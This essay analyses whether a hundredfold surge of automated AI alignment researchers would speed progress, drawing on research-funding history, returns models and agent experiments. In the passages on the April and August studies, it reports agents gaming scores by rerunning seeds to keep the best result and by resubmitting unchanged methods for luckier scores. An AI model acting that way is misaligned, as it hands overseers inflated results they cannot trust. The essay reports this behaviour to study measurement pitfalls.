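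The data include no large research workforce of AI agents, and the usual way of measuring research effort does not work for them. Bloom and colleagues treat lower-paid researchers as less talented, which is sensible in a human labor market, but AARs are cheap because computation is cheap. At the April price, 100,000 researcher-years of AAR work costs $4.4 billion, which would hire about 15,000 human researchers at $150 an hour. By the standard method, the hundredfold surge would therefore count as roughly 15-fold, and at the August price as less than threefold. An economist could use a measure of quality instead of price, but would need experiments with AARs to learn what an AAR-hour is worth.

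### When research effort did rise suddenly

Governments have sometimes increased research funding much faster than usual. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, from about $13.7 billion to about $27 billion. The budget grew about 15% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is fast for a large research agency but still only one doubling in five years.

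Universities expanded to make use of the money, and researchers kept submitting more applications after the budget stopped growing. The share of applications funded then fell from about 30% to about 20% within a few years. A temporary surge can leave a field with more people and projects than it can support afterwards, though developers can switch off AARs without ending anyone's career.

We can learn little about the returns to research from the doubling of the NIH's budget, because there was no similar agency with a flat budget to compare it with, and many medical discoveries take more than a decade to help patients. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, the years of life saved by falling cancer mortality peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people and had fallen to about 60 in the 2000s. The decline did not visibly reverse after the extra money, but the data end in 2006, too early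 to include most of its effects.

Some wartime research programs grew on a scale closer to the surge. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar during the Second World War, grew about a hundredfold, from a few dozen people in late 1940 to nearly 4,000 in 1945. It designed roughly a hundred radar systems. But it began with a British invention, the cavity magnetron, which made compact and powerful radar possible. Many of its physicists also moved from other research, so physics as a whole grew much less than the laboratory did.

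The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but most of them built or ran industrial plants, so counting them all as researchers would greatly overstate the research effort. The project shows that a large organization can grow very quickly and still succeed at a hard technical task. But estimating returns requires knowing how much less a workforce half the size would have achieved, which is much harder to determine.

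COVID-19 produced the fastest redirection of research in recent history. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. Researchers published more than 100,000 papers on the disease in 2020, starting from zero. That growth is meaningless as a ratio, because a large amount of relevant research already existed. Vaccine developers drew on years of work on related coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the molecule in the first vaccine.

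Trials of Covid-19 treatments were less efficient than the vaccine program. A large British trial called RECOVERY found within about three months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. But many other teams ran trials too small to show whether a drug worked. Several hundred such trials can take more effort than RECOVERY and still provide less evidence about which drugs work, so how a surge is organized may matter as much as its size.

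These examples don't provide a usable value of r or λ. They are also a biased sample, because people remember the crash programs that worked. Radar and vaccines both had a clear goal and a reliable test of success, so they are a better guide to alignment work that can be scored than to conceptual research.

### How much weight to give the past

The best argument for extrapolating is that some simple relationships have held over very large ranges. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold, with no sign that the relationship was about to break. Forethought also points to experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. The costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production, across several orders of magnitude. Someone who fitted such a curve to an early 20-fold range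 and extended it another 20-fold would have predicted costs well.

Forethought concedes that these curves describe production rather than research, and that they are often attributed to companies learning from practice. The curves also come from technologies that people study partly because they kept improving for decades. I still count them as moderate evidence against a curve that flattens abruptly just beyond the present, at least for a field that isn't close to running out of problems.

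A more serious objection is that estimating r requires a series of numbers for A, and nobody has one for alignment. Bloom and colleagues dropped many possible cases because they couldn't match a field's progress with the research behind it. One was the falling price of light, which depended on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, each with its own research. Alignment is harder still because people don't agree on what progress would look like. A forecaster therefore has to borrow r from another field, and the values in the table range from 0.1 to 5.

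*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) shows how much judgment it takes to borrow an estimate even for AI software, where the data are much better. Davidson and Houlden start from the r of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to about 4 because better training methods also make AI more capable, and because improvements after the main training run add to the gains. They then lower it to 1.7 because the supply of computation stops growing in their scenario, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before the scenario begins. The final estimate is close to the first, but the range has widened from 0.8–2.4 to 0.4–3.6, so the upper end is now nine times the lower end instead of three times.

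Their scenario begins with a 900-fold increase in research labor, from replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times faster. They estimate the immediate effect from surveys of researchers, other forecasts and a simple model with a λ of 0.6, rather than by extrapolating r, and settle on a speed-up between 2-fold and 32-fold. They use r only after the jump, to determine whether progress accelerates or slows, and let it fall steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling. This approach is sensible because it uses historical data for the slower process and other evidence for the sudden jump.

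For the base case too, the historical record gives good reason to expect diminishing returns and to doubt any forecast that 100 times the labor will bring 100 times the progress. It also offers some support for extending a curve by a doubling or two. With λ at 0.55, the surge raises the stock by 1.8 doublings, and the three fitted curves predict further progress equal to 27% to 63% of all past progress. With λ at 1, the stock rises by 4.4 doublings, and the forecasts range from 56% to 186%. A developer can narrow these ranges only by deliberately increasing the number of AARs quickly and measuring how they perform.

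## Experiments that scale up AI research effort

No one has yet tested a hundredfold surge in alignment research. Several groups have run smaller experiments in which they scored AI agents' work on a problem and measured how much the scores improved with more time or money. Anthropic ran two of these experiments on alignment problems. Others covered language-model training, programming and mathematics, and some of those ran for longer or included many more problems.

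### Alignment problems with a score

The April study by Wen and colleagues used weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day oversee AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, the strong model learned from the weak model's unreliable judgments about which of two chatbot replies was better. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

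Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached 0.23. The best method from the nine AARs reached 0.97. The AARs worked for a total of 800 hours, which is 0.4 researcher-years if an AAR-hour is worth a human hour.

A score capped at 1 is a poor guide to what a much larger effort would achieve. At their average rate, the AARs would have closed the rest of the gap in another 32 hours, so almost all of a hundredfold surge on this one problem would have been wasted. Progress can instead be measured in halvings of the remaining gap, which have no ceiling. The AARs cut the gap from 0.77 to 0.03, or 4.7 halvings, but the last halving was worth only 0.03 on the original scale, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

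The AARs could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to score well by luck. In an extreme case, an AAR trained a model many times with different random seeds (numbers that set the chance elements of training), kept the best result and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

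Tests on new tasks gave mixed results. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, having tried only one simple way of doing it. Still, a curve of the original score against AAR-hours would overstate how quickly the AARs were approaching a method that developers could use.

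Much of this success depended on giving the AARs distinct starting directions. A second team of nine AARs without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar ideas. It reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. That is about 1.3 halvings of the gap, compared with 4.7 for the team with directions.

Chen and colleagues designed the August study to make lucky or narrow improvements less likely. For each of ten alignment failures, five AARs worked for up to 48 hours on training a small model to behave better. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and a method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the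 model's general abilities.

Scores rose on all ten failures. The leading method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AARs had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the AARs had only one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't generalize.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each method. The AARs beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five AARs worked on each failure, so they put in an average of 32 AAR-hours per failure, compared with up to 34 hours for the researchers. The researchers were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the failures, none of their proposals scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities, and excluding those three raises the AARs'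 average time to 8.6 hours. The result therefore supports valuing an AAR-hour at roughly one human hour on tasks with a score, if the human can't run experiments.

Chen and colleagues point out that the AARs' result is biased in their favor because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. Suppose all 150 are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best will then look about 5 points better than it is. With 15,000 methods, the overestimate grows to about 8 points, so a hundredfold increase in attempts can produce apparent progress even if the AARs find nothing better. Some AARs exploited this by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a luckier score. These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating.

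*AIRA₂* (2026), a Meta project on AI research agents, reports that agents that choose solutions by their validation scores overfit to those scores and then perform worse as the search continues. A reliable returns curve therefore needs a fresh test at every level of effort, because a single test at the end can't show where real progress stopped.

In the August study, when Chen and colleagues removed the forum where AARs read one another's results, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the initial literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once. The two unmodified set-ups differ by 6.1 points, almost exactly the forum's apparent benefit, although the two comparisons may have been made at different stages. The forum probably helps, but these figures are too noisy to show how much.

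Human guidance made no visible difference either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's specific idea did about as well as thirty in which the AARs chose their own direction, and giving five AARs five different human ideas didn't help. This seems to conflict with the April result, but April's directions were deliberately vague. Wen and colleagues also found that AARs did much worse when they had to start from a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance.

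Chen and colleagues also tried having one model align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what developers will eventually need. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet was optimizing its score on that same audit, and the 65% is again the best of many attempts. Anthropic's own training also had to address far more than ten failures. The experiment shows that a little work can get close to the released model's score on a measurable target, but not how much more work it would take to gain the last seven points.

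### Why agents gain quickly and then slow down

METR tested larger budgets on the NanoGPT speedrun. The best agent's "expenditure horizon", METR's term for the budget at which people catch up with an agent, was $3,300. This figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR assumed that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. At $1,000 per 1% cut, the horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400.

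The newer agents' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. But when METR retested the solutions, the best agent had cut training time by only about 1.5%, and the apparent progress of the two weakest agents turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60% of the best agent's improvement good enough to adopt.

These runs also covered a small range of effort. METR estimates that people had already spent about 1,650 hours on the contest, worth about $250,000. A $10,000 run therefore adds 4% to the effort stock, measured in money. To match the 21-fold rise in the base case, METR would have to spend $5 million.

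Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for agents that do well on small budgets and poorly on large ones. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a robot that picks cheaply and quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can eventually reach every apple. The share of apples left on the tree is

h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H),

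where h is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for h.) The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, which only people can.

The table shows an invented example. Agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. People can pick 63% of all the apples on the tree with $100,000.

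| Budget | Picked by people alone | Picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $50,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $51,000. Running the agents a second time, for another $50,000, adds only about 0.3% of the apples. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, one agent can be as good as one human without two agents being as good as two humans. The best plan is to spend the first $18,000 on agents and the rest on people, because the agents will already have picked five-sixths of the apples they can reach.

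This model gives less reason to expect large gains from a surge than a logarithmic model does. Every doubling adds some progress under a logarithm, but here a hundredfold increase in the same agents ends up at a fixed ceiling. That ceiling applies only to one generation of AI on one problem. More capable AI has a higher ceiling, and human discoveries can bring further advances within an agent's reach, an effect the model leaves out. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect progress to jump with each new generation of agents, although frequent releases may make total progress look smooth.

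A test of agents at a different starting point broadly supports them. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs by 18 models on another version of the NanoGPT contest, where agents had to reach a fixed level of performance in as few training steps as possible. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each run had eight powerful chips and no internet access.

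Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both tests. In METR's, it started from code that people had already optimized heavily and cut training time by about 1.5%. In Prime Intellect's, it started from a baseline with known room for improvement and cut the number of steps by 8%. The tests measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but an agent should gain more where people haven't yet made the easy improvements.

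The next table shows how much of the gap between the baseline and the human record some of the models closed.

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Time to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 days |
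| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 days |

Fable 5, the best performer, cut the steps to 3,010 in a day and to 2,726 in 8.7 days, so it doubled its progress in nearly nine times as long. Those two points fit equally well to a logarithm that adds 13 percentage points per doubling of time and to a power law with an exponent of 0.32. Extended to 100 days, the logarithm reaches 128% of the gap, well past the human record, and the power law reaches 180%. An apple-picking curve could instead level off soon after the 82% reached in 8.7 days. The data cover only a ninefold range of effort, which is too narrow to show which curve is right.

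A one-day test wouldn't have predicted the final order. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished well behind them. Returns to extra effort seem to vary between models at least as much as early results do, so a developer choosing which AAR to copy 10,000 times can't assume that the one with the best first-day results is the best choice.

These results look better than a typical run because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one after a day. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three will be about 40 steps ahead of the average, which is 6% of the gap. Cheating and lucky scoring are less of a concern here than in the April study, because a record had to hold up on average over eight training runs with fixed seeds.

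The runs also suggest that many copies would duplicate one another's work. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models differed mainly in how they ran experiments. They tested borderline results more carefully and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed.

An earlier experiment in the same contest depended even more on human ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. They could read new methods as people published them, and needed new human records to keep improving. When the rules required every idea to be new, they couldn't beat the baseline. Three months later, Fable 5 did much better without the internet, as one would expect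 if newer models can find ideas that are harder to reach.

An agent's progress can flatten before it runs out of reachable ideas. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that agents become more cautious as their record of past attempts grows. On a programming-contest problem, agents at first changed about 100 lines of code at a time. After a few dollars' worth of work, a single agent was changing only a few lines, and its reasoning was at most a third of its original length.

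Tan and colleagues took agents whose progress had stalled and gave them 30 more attempts each. Single agents that kept their history improved by 1.6%, while those that restarted with only their best solution improved by 4.5%, at about half the cost. Teams of four improved by 1.4% and 9.2% respectively. Fitting a curve to the stalled runs would therefore have underestimated how far the agents could improve. But repeated restarts had diminishing returns. On this problem, the first restart raised a team's average score by 11.2% and the third by 1.7%.

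### A surge across 4,000 problems

The closest thing to a real surge has happened in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group represents a solution to, or progress on, a different problem, the groups cover about 9% of the problems.

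The effort per problem was small. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole campaign took 12,000 hours, or six researcher-years if an hour of AI work counts as one human hour. That is far less than the base case's 100,000 researcher-years, though an hour of such a model's work may not be equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

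The result is good evidence that research problems vary enormously in difficulty. Some open problems were solved within hours, while about nine out of ten weren't. How long a problem has been open is also a poor guide to how hard an AI will find it, because people may never have tried the right approach or may have given it little attention.

Testing at one level of effort doesn't show how difficulty is distributed, however. Suppose difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the easiest of the 4,000 problems takes the model 18 minutes. The first tenfold range of difficulty, from 18 minutes to three hours, then contains 9% of the problems, and 300 hours on each problem would bring the total solved to 28%. If the easiest takes less than two minutes, the same 9% covers a hundredfold range, and 300 hours would bring the total to only 19%. If the unsolved problems are all beyond the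 model's reach, the extra time would solve none of them. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by giving the model ten times as long, and then a hundred times as long, on a random sample of the problems it failed to solve.

The apple-picking model predicts that much of the success comes from trying a strong new AI model on problems that no such model has attempted. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed earlier that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd problems from one well-known collection, with about six hundred left. Tao suggested that a few more might be solved after the next big advance in AI models. Those earlier figures imply a success rate of about 8%, which is close to OpenAI's, but the lists of problems are different and the match may be a coincidence.

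The measured output here also depends on what is counted. The campaign produced 722 manuscripts but only 372 groups of results, and some results are partial. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". A count of problems also gives an important theorem the same weight as a minor one.

The way the work was divided is the most encouraging feature for alignment. With 4,000 separate problems, thousands of agents can work at once without repeating one another, so the parallelization penalty almost disappears. A surge in alignment research could have the same advantage wherever developers can list many separate problems and recognize when each is solved, which is much easier for a proof than for most claims about whether an AI system is safe.

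### Measuring the effect of more agents

None of these experiments shows what happens when a hundred agents work on a problem instead of one. The table lists what each varied.

| Experiment | Agents per problem | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 9 | Time, and whether agents had distinct starting directions |
| Chen and colleagues | Usually 5 | Time, and access to shared results or human ideas |
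| METR | 1 | Money spent, and the model |
| Prime Intellect (August) | 1 | Time, and the model |
| OpenAI's mathematics campaign | Not a comparison of team sizes | The problem |

Over a longer run, an agent slows down partly because it has already found the easy improvements, which would happen even if it never duplicated anything. A surge adds duplication to this slowdown, so the slope of a single agent's curve can't be used to estimate λ, the parallelization penalty.

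Tan and colleagues come closer, since they compared one agent with four. They held total cost constant, so each of the four had a quarter of the budget. The table gives average results over three runs. The last column shows results for four agents that could see one another's solutions and periodically discarded all but the best.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
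| Programming contest (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Speeding up a small program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Second optimization problem (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four agents beat a single agent working for the same total number of hours on three of the four tasks. If λ is below 1, the single agent should have won, because it never repeats its own work. One reason it lost is that shorter sessions leave each of the four agents with less history to make it cautious. Another is that one bad run matters less when there are four agents. On the programming contest, the best of the three single-agent runs scored 961,000, almost the same as the average for four agents. So the result doesn't mean that λ is above 1, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if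 a developer added agents while keeping the budget per agent fixed.

Sharing results doesn't reliably prevent duplicated work. In *AReaL-RSI*, agents with specialized roles produced programs with running times up to 28% shorter than those from independent agents, and up to 34% shorter than those from agents that shared results without roles. On at least one task, sharing alone must therefore have produced programs about 10% slower than independent work did. *Stateless Language Agents* offers a cleaner way to study how to organize a team, by restarting different versions of it from the same saved state of the research. In its tests, removing either assigned experiments or each agent's focused instructions reduced average progress.

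One experiment did increase the number of agents. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own physical robot and let the agents copy successful training methods from one another. Larger groups took much less time to find a method with a high success rate. But they also had more robots, so the experiment measures the combined effect of adding agents and equipment, and a surge in AARs may not bring a matching increase in chips.

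Trammell has proposed a more direct test. Developers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as NanoGPT, for the same length of time. They would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much those tools raise that size.

A fixed period keeps the starting point and the time the same for every group, but the larger groups will still get further and meet harder problems. One way around this is to compare how long groups take to reach the same result. In the standard model of research, a given level of progress needs a given total of effort, and n agents supply effort n^λ times as fast as one. If one agent takes T₁ days and n agents take Tₙ, then

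λ = ln(T₁ ÷ Tₙ) ÷ ln(n).

If 100 agents do in one day what a single agent does in ten, λ is 0.5. If they need two and a half days, λ is 0.3. The rising difficulty of the problem cancels out because the group and the single agent have made the same amount of progress. The single agent would have to run for much longer than the group, preferably with periodic restarts so that its caution doesn't exaggerate the group's advantage.

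No one appears to have published such an experiment yet, though it wouldn't be expensive by the standards of AI companies. Groups of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents, each working for five days, would use about 17,000 agent-hours. At April's rate of $22 per agent-hour, that would cost about $380,000, or $1.1 million for three repetitions, plus the cost of running the smallest groups for longer.

The same design would work for alignment if the problem had enough room for improvement. The April task would need changes, since nine agents nearly reached the maximum score and any larger group would have scored about the same. Developers would also need to run the test twice, once with a fixed supply of chips for the whole group and once with a fixed supply for each agent. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether progress slowed because the agents were duplicating work or because they were waiting for chips.

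## Limits on speed that only a surge would reveal

A hundred AARs that share one set of chips may spend much of their time waiting for access. A field that grows by 20% a year rarely has this problem, because it can buy chips as it hires people. It also has time to finish one experiment before planning the next, and its new recruits can do the same kinds of work as its existing staff. A hundredfold surge within a year may have none of these advantages, and a returns curve fitted to slow growth would not account for their absence.

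The calculations below use the base case and set λ, the parallelization penalty, to 1. A lower λ would reduce most of the results further.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

The economist Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so a larger team would become useful.

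Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps researchers divide up work, do the pieces at the same time and put the results back together. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, effective research effort is the lesser of the raw effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can put to use. He thinks raw effort has usually been the scarcer of the two, which would explain why the standard growth models could leave the other out.

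Above Trammell's ceiling, extra researchers add nothing until the technology improves, whereas with λ at 0.55 every extra researcher adds something, and enough of them can produce any rate of progress. If the field in the base case can use at most 20,000 researcher-years in one year, the surge raises its stock of researcher-years to 25,000 instead of 105,000. Under logarithmic returns, that yields about 9 times a normal year's progress instead of 17, and a thousandfold surge would yield no more than that.

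Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is, but a forecaster can roughly estimate it by counting sequential steps. Suppose a line of research needs 20 experiments, each lasting a week, and people need three weeks after each one to analyze the results and prepare the next, for a total of 80 weeks. If AARs do the analysis and preparation instantly, the research still takes 20 weeks, so even unlimited labor makes it only four times as fast. A surge would let AARs start a hundred such lines at once, but that helps only if the field has that many worth pursuing.

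Researchers can't get around this by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions to try. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before choosing others. Many experiments also include long calculations in which each step depends on the one before. With more chips, researchers can run more of these calculations at once, but shortening any one of them takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

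For alignment, the longest step may be waiting for the next AI system. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the time between AI generations is very unlikely to shrink to almost nothing. If that time has a minimum, progress speeds up as the gap shrinks, then settles into steady exponential growth at machine speed. In the plan where Agent N helps to align Agent N+1, a minimum of three months would allow at most four rounds in the surge year. AARs could prepare for a later system, but they couldn't test their methods on it until it existed.

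Trammell's model has three possible outcomes once AI does the research and its improvements feed back into further research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, it never gets in the way, and the standard forecasts of explosive progress still apply.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
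- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

These outcomes describe a process with no fixed end. A one-year surge depends more on the initial ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and AI has a clear advantage there. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time increase in this ceiling, because AI copies share knowledge easily. AI researchers presumably also won't leave to found competing companies, and some growth models suggest that preventing such departures would help technology a great deal. But the ceiling would still be finite, and raising it further would take research with its own sequential steps.

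### Tasks that AI can't do

A surge of AARs multiplies only the work that AARs can do. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much the remaining human work can hold back the rest. He treats research as a large number of tasks and combines their outputs, r, into a rate of progress:

progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ), where θ (theta) is below zero.

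The value of θ sets how strongly the weakest tasks limit the total. At θ = −1 the formula is the harmonic mean, which also gives a car's average speed over stretches of equal length. One slow stretch lowers that average a lot, however fast the others are. In the limit as θ approaches minus infinity, progress depends only on the task with the lowest output, and economists call the tasks strict complements.

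The greatest possible speed-up on a fixed budget follows in a few steps. Suppose people do all the tasks at first and spread the budget evenly, so that every task has an output of 1 and progress is also 1. AI then takes over all but a share ρ (rho) of the tasks, with unlimited productivity. The AI tasks now cost nothing, and r^θ is zero for each of them because θ is negative. The whole budget can go to the human tasks, whose output rises to 1/ρ. Progress becomes

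(ρ × (1/ρ)^θ)^(1/θ) = (1/ρ)^((θ − 1)/θ).

If AI does 90% of the tasks, ρ is 0.1. The exponent is 1 for strict complements, so the greatest speed-up is 10-fold. At θ = −1 the exponent is 2, so the greatest speed-up is 100-fold. Jones's example gives 225-fold at θ = −1 because he assumes a third of the budget already goes to machines and lets all those machines become unlimited too. He points out that this is generous, since better AI doesn't improve a telescope or a centrifuge.

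The table's last column assumes the base case's hundredfold surge instead of unlimited AI, with 1,000 people working alongside AARs that supply 99,000 researcher-years. Its formula comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which combines tasks in the same way.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Greatest speed-up, strict complements | Greatest speed-up, θ = −1 | Hundredfold surge, θ = −1 |
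|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

With strict complements, the hundredfold surge reaches the maximum possible speed-up in every row. A forecaster can put these speed-ups into a returns curve in place of the surge factor. If AI does 90% of the tasks, logarithmic returns then give 6 times a normal year's progress for strict complements and 14 times at θ = −1. If AI does half the tasks, the results are about 2 and 3 times.

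All these speed-ups depend on people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does 90% of the tasks and nobody switches tasks, unlimited AI speeds up research only 10-fold at θ = −1, and not at all for strict complements. People may not be able to switch quickly enough in a one-year surge. An engineer whose programming work goes to AARs won't necessarily become good at conceptual alignment research within a few months.

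Jones has some evidence that θ is near −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, they compared teams made up of different people, not divisions of labor between people and AI. Jones also suggests asking whether progress exploded when some important task became vastly easier. He estimates that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

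The result depends heavily on θ, which no one has measured for alignment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a baseline equivalent to a θ of −0.64, at which unlimited AI that does 90% of the tasks could speed up research about 370-fold. If the tasks were strict complements, the speedup would be 10-fold.

### How much of the work agents can finish

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research can be done by agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

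Success also depended on the length of the task. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures had been 23% and 13%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

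If AI could do 46% of all research tasks, unlimited AI would speed up research between 1.9-fold, for strict complements, and 3.4-fold, at θ = −1. But the 46% is a success rate on assigned tasks, and staff probably give agents the work that suits them, so the true share of all research could be lower. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did, while people decided what needed doing. On the other hand, an agent that fails three times in four can still save a lot of labor if its failures are quick to spot and another attempt may succeed.

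How unevenly agents automate a project matters as much as the average share they automate. Suppose monitoring and serving code each make up half of a project, and agents take over 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the serving code. They then do 52% of the project, and most of the remaining human work is on serving code. A thousand more agents that are good at monitoring would hardly help. In alignment research, conceptual work may be the part that agents automate least, so a forecaster should ask what share of researchers' time it takes up now.

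A list of today's tasks may also understate people's share of future work, since new tools can create new tasks for them. Jones's discussant, Bronwyn Hall, observed that computing transformed some tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones.

### Chips for experiments

AI that can do every cognitive task still needs computing power (compute) for its experiments. How much this limits a surge depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ (sigma). σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and adding labor to a fixed supply of compute eventually stops helping. When σ is 1 or more, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute.

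*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings of one attempt to measure σ for AI research inconclusive. The data came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek and covered various years from 2014 to 2024. Depending on how one counts compute, they give a σ of 2.58 or −0.10. The first means that labor can easily replace compute, and the second means that it can hardly replace it at all. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero.)

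The disagreement comes from what counts as an experiment. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could replace labor. But research on the most capable models may need experiments nearly as large as the models themselves. The models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages. If labor could replace such experiments, the companies should have cut back on them and relied more on people, but the data show almost no sign that they did.

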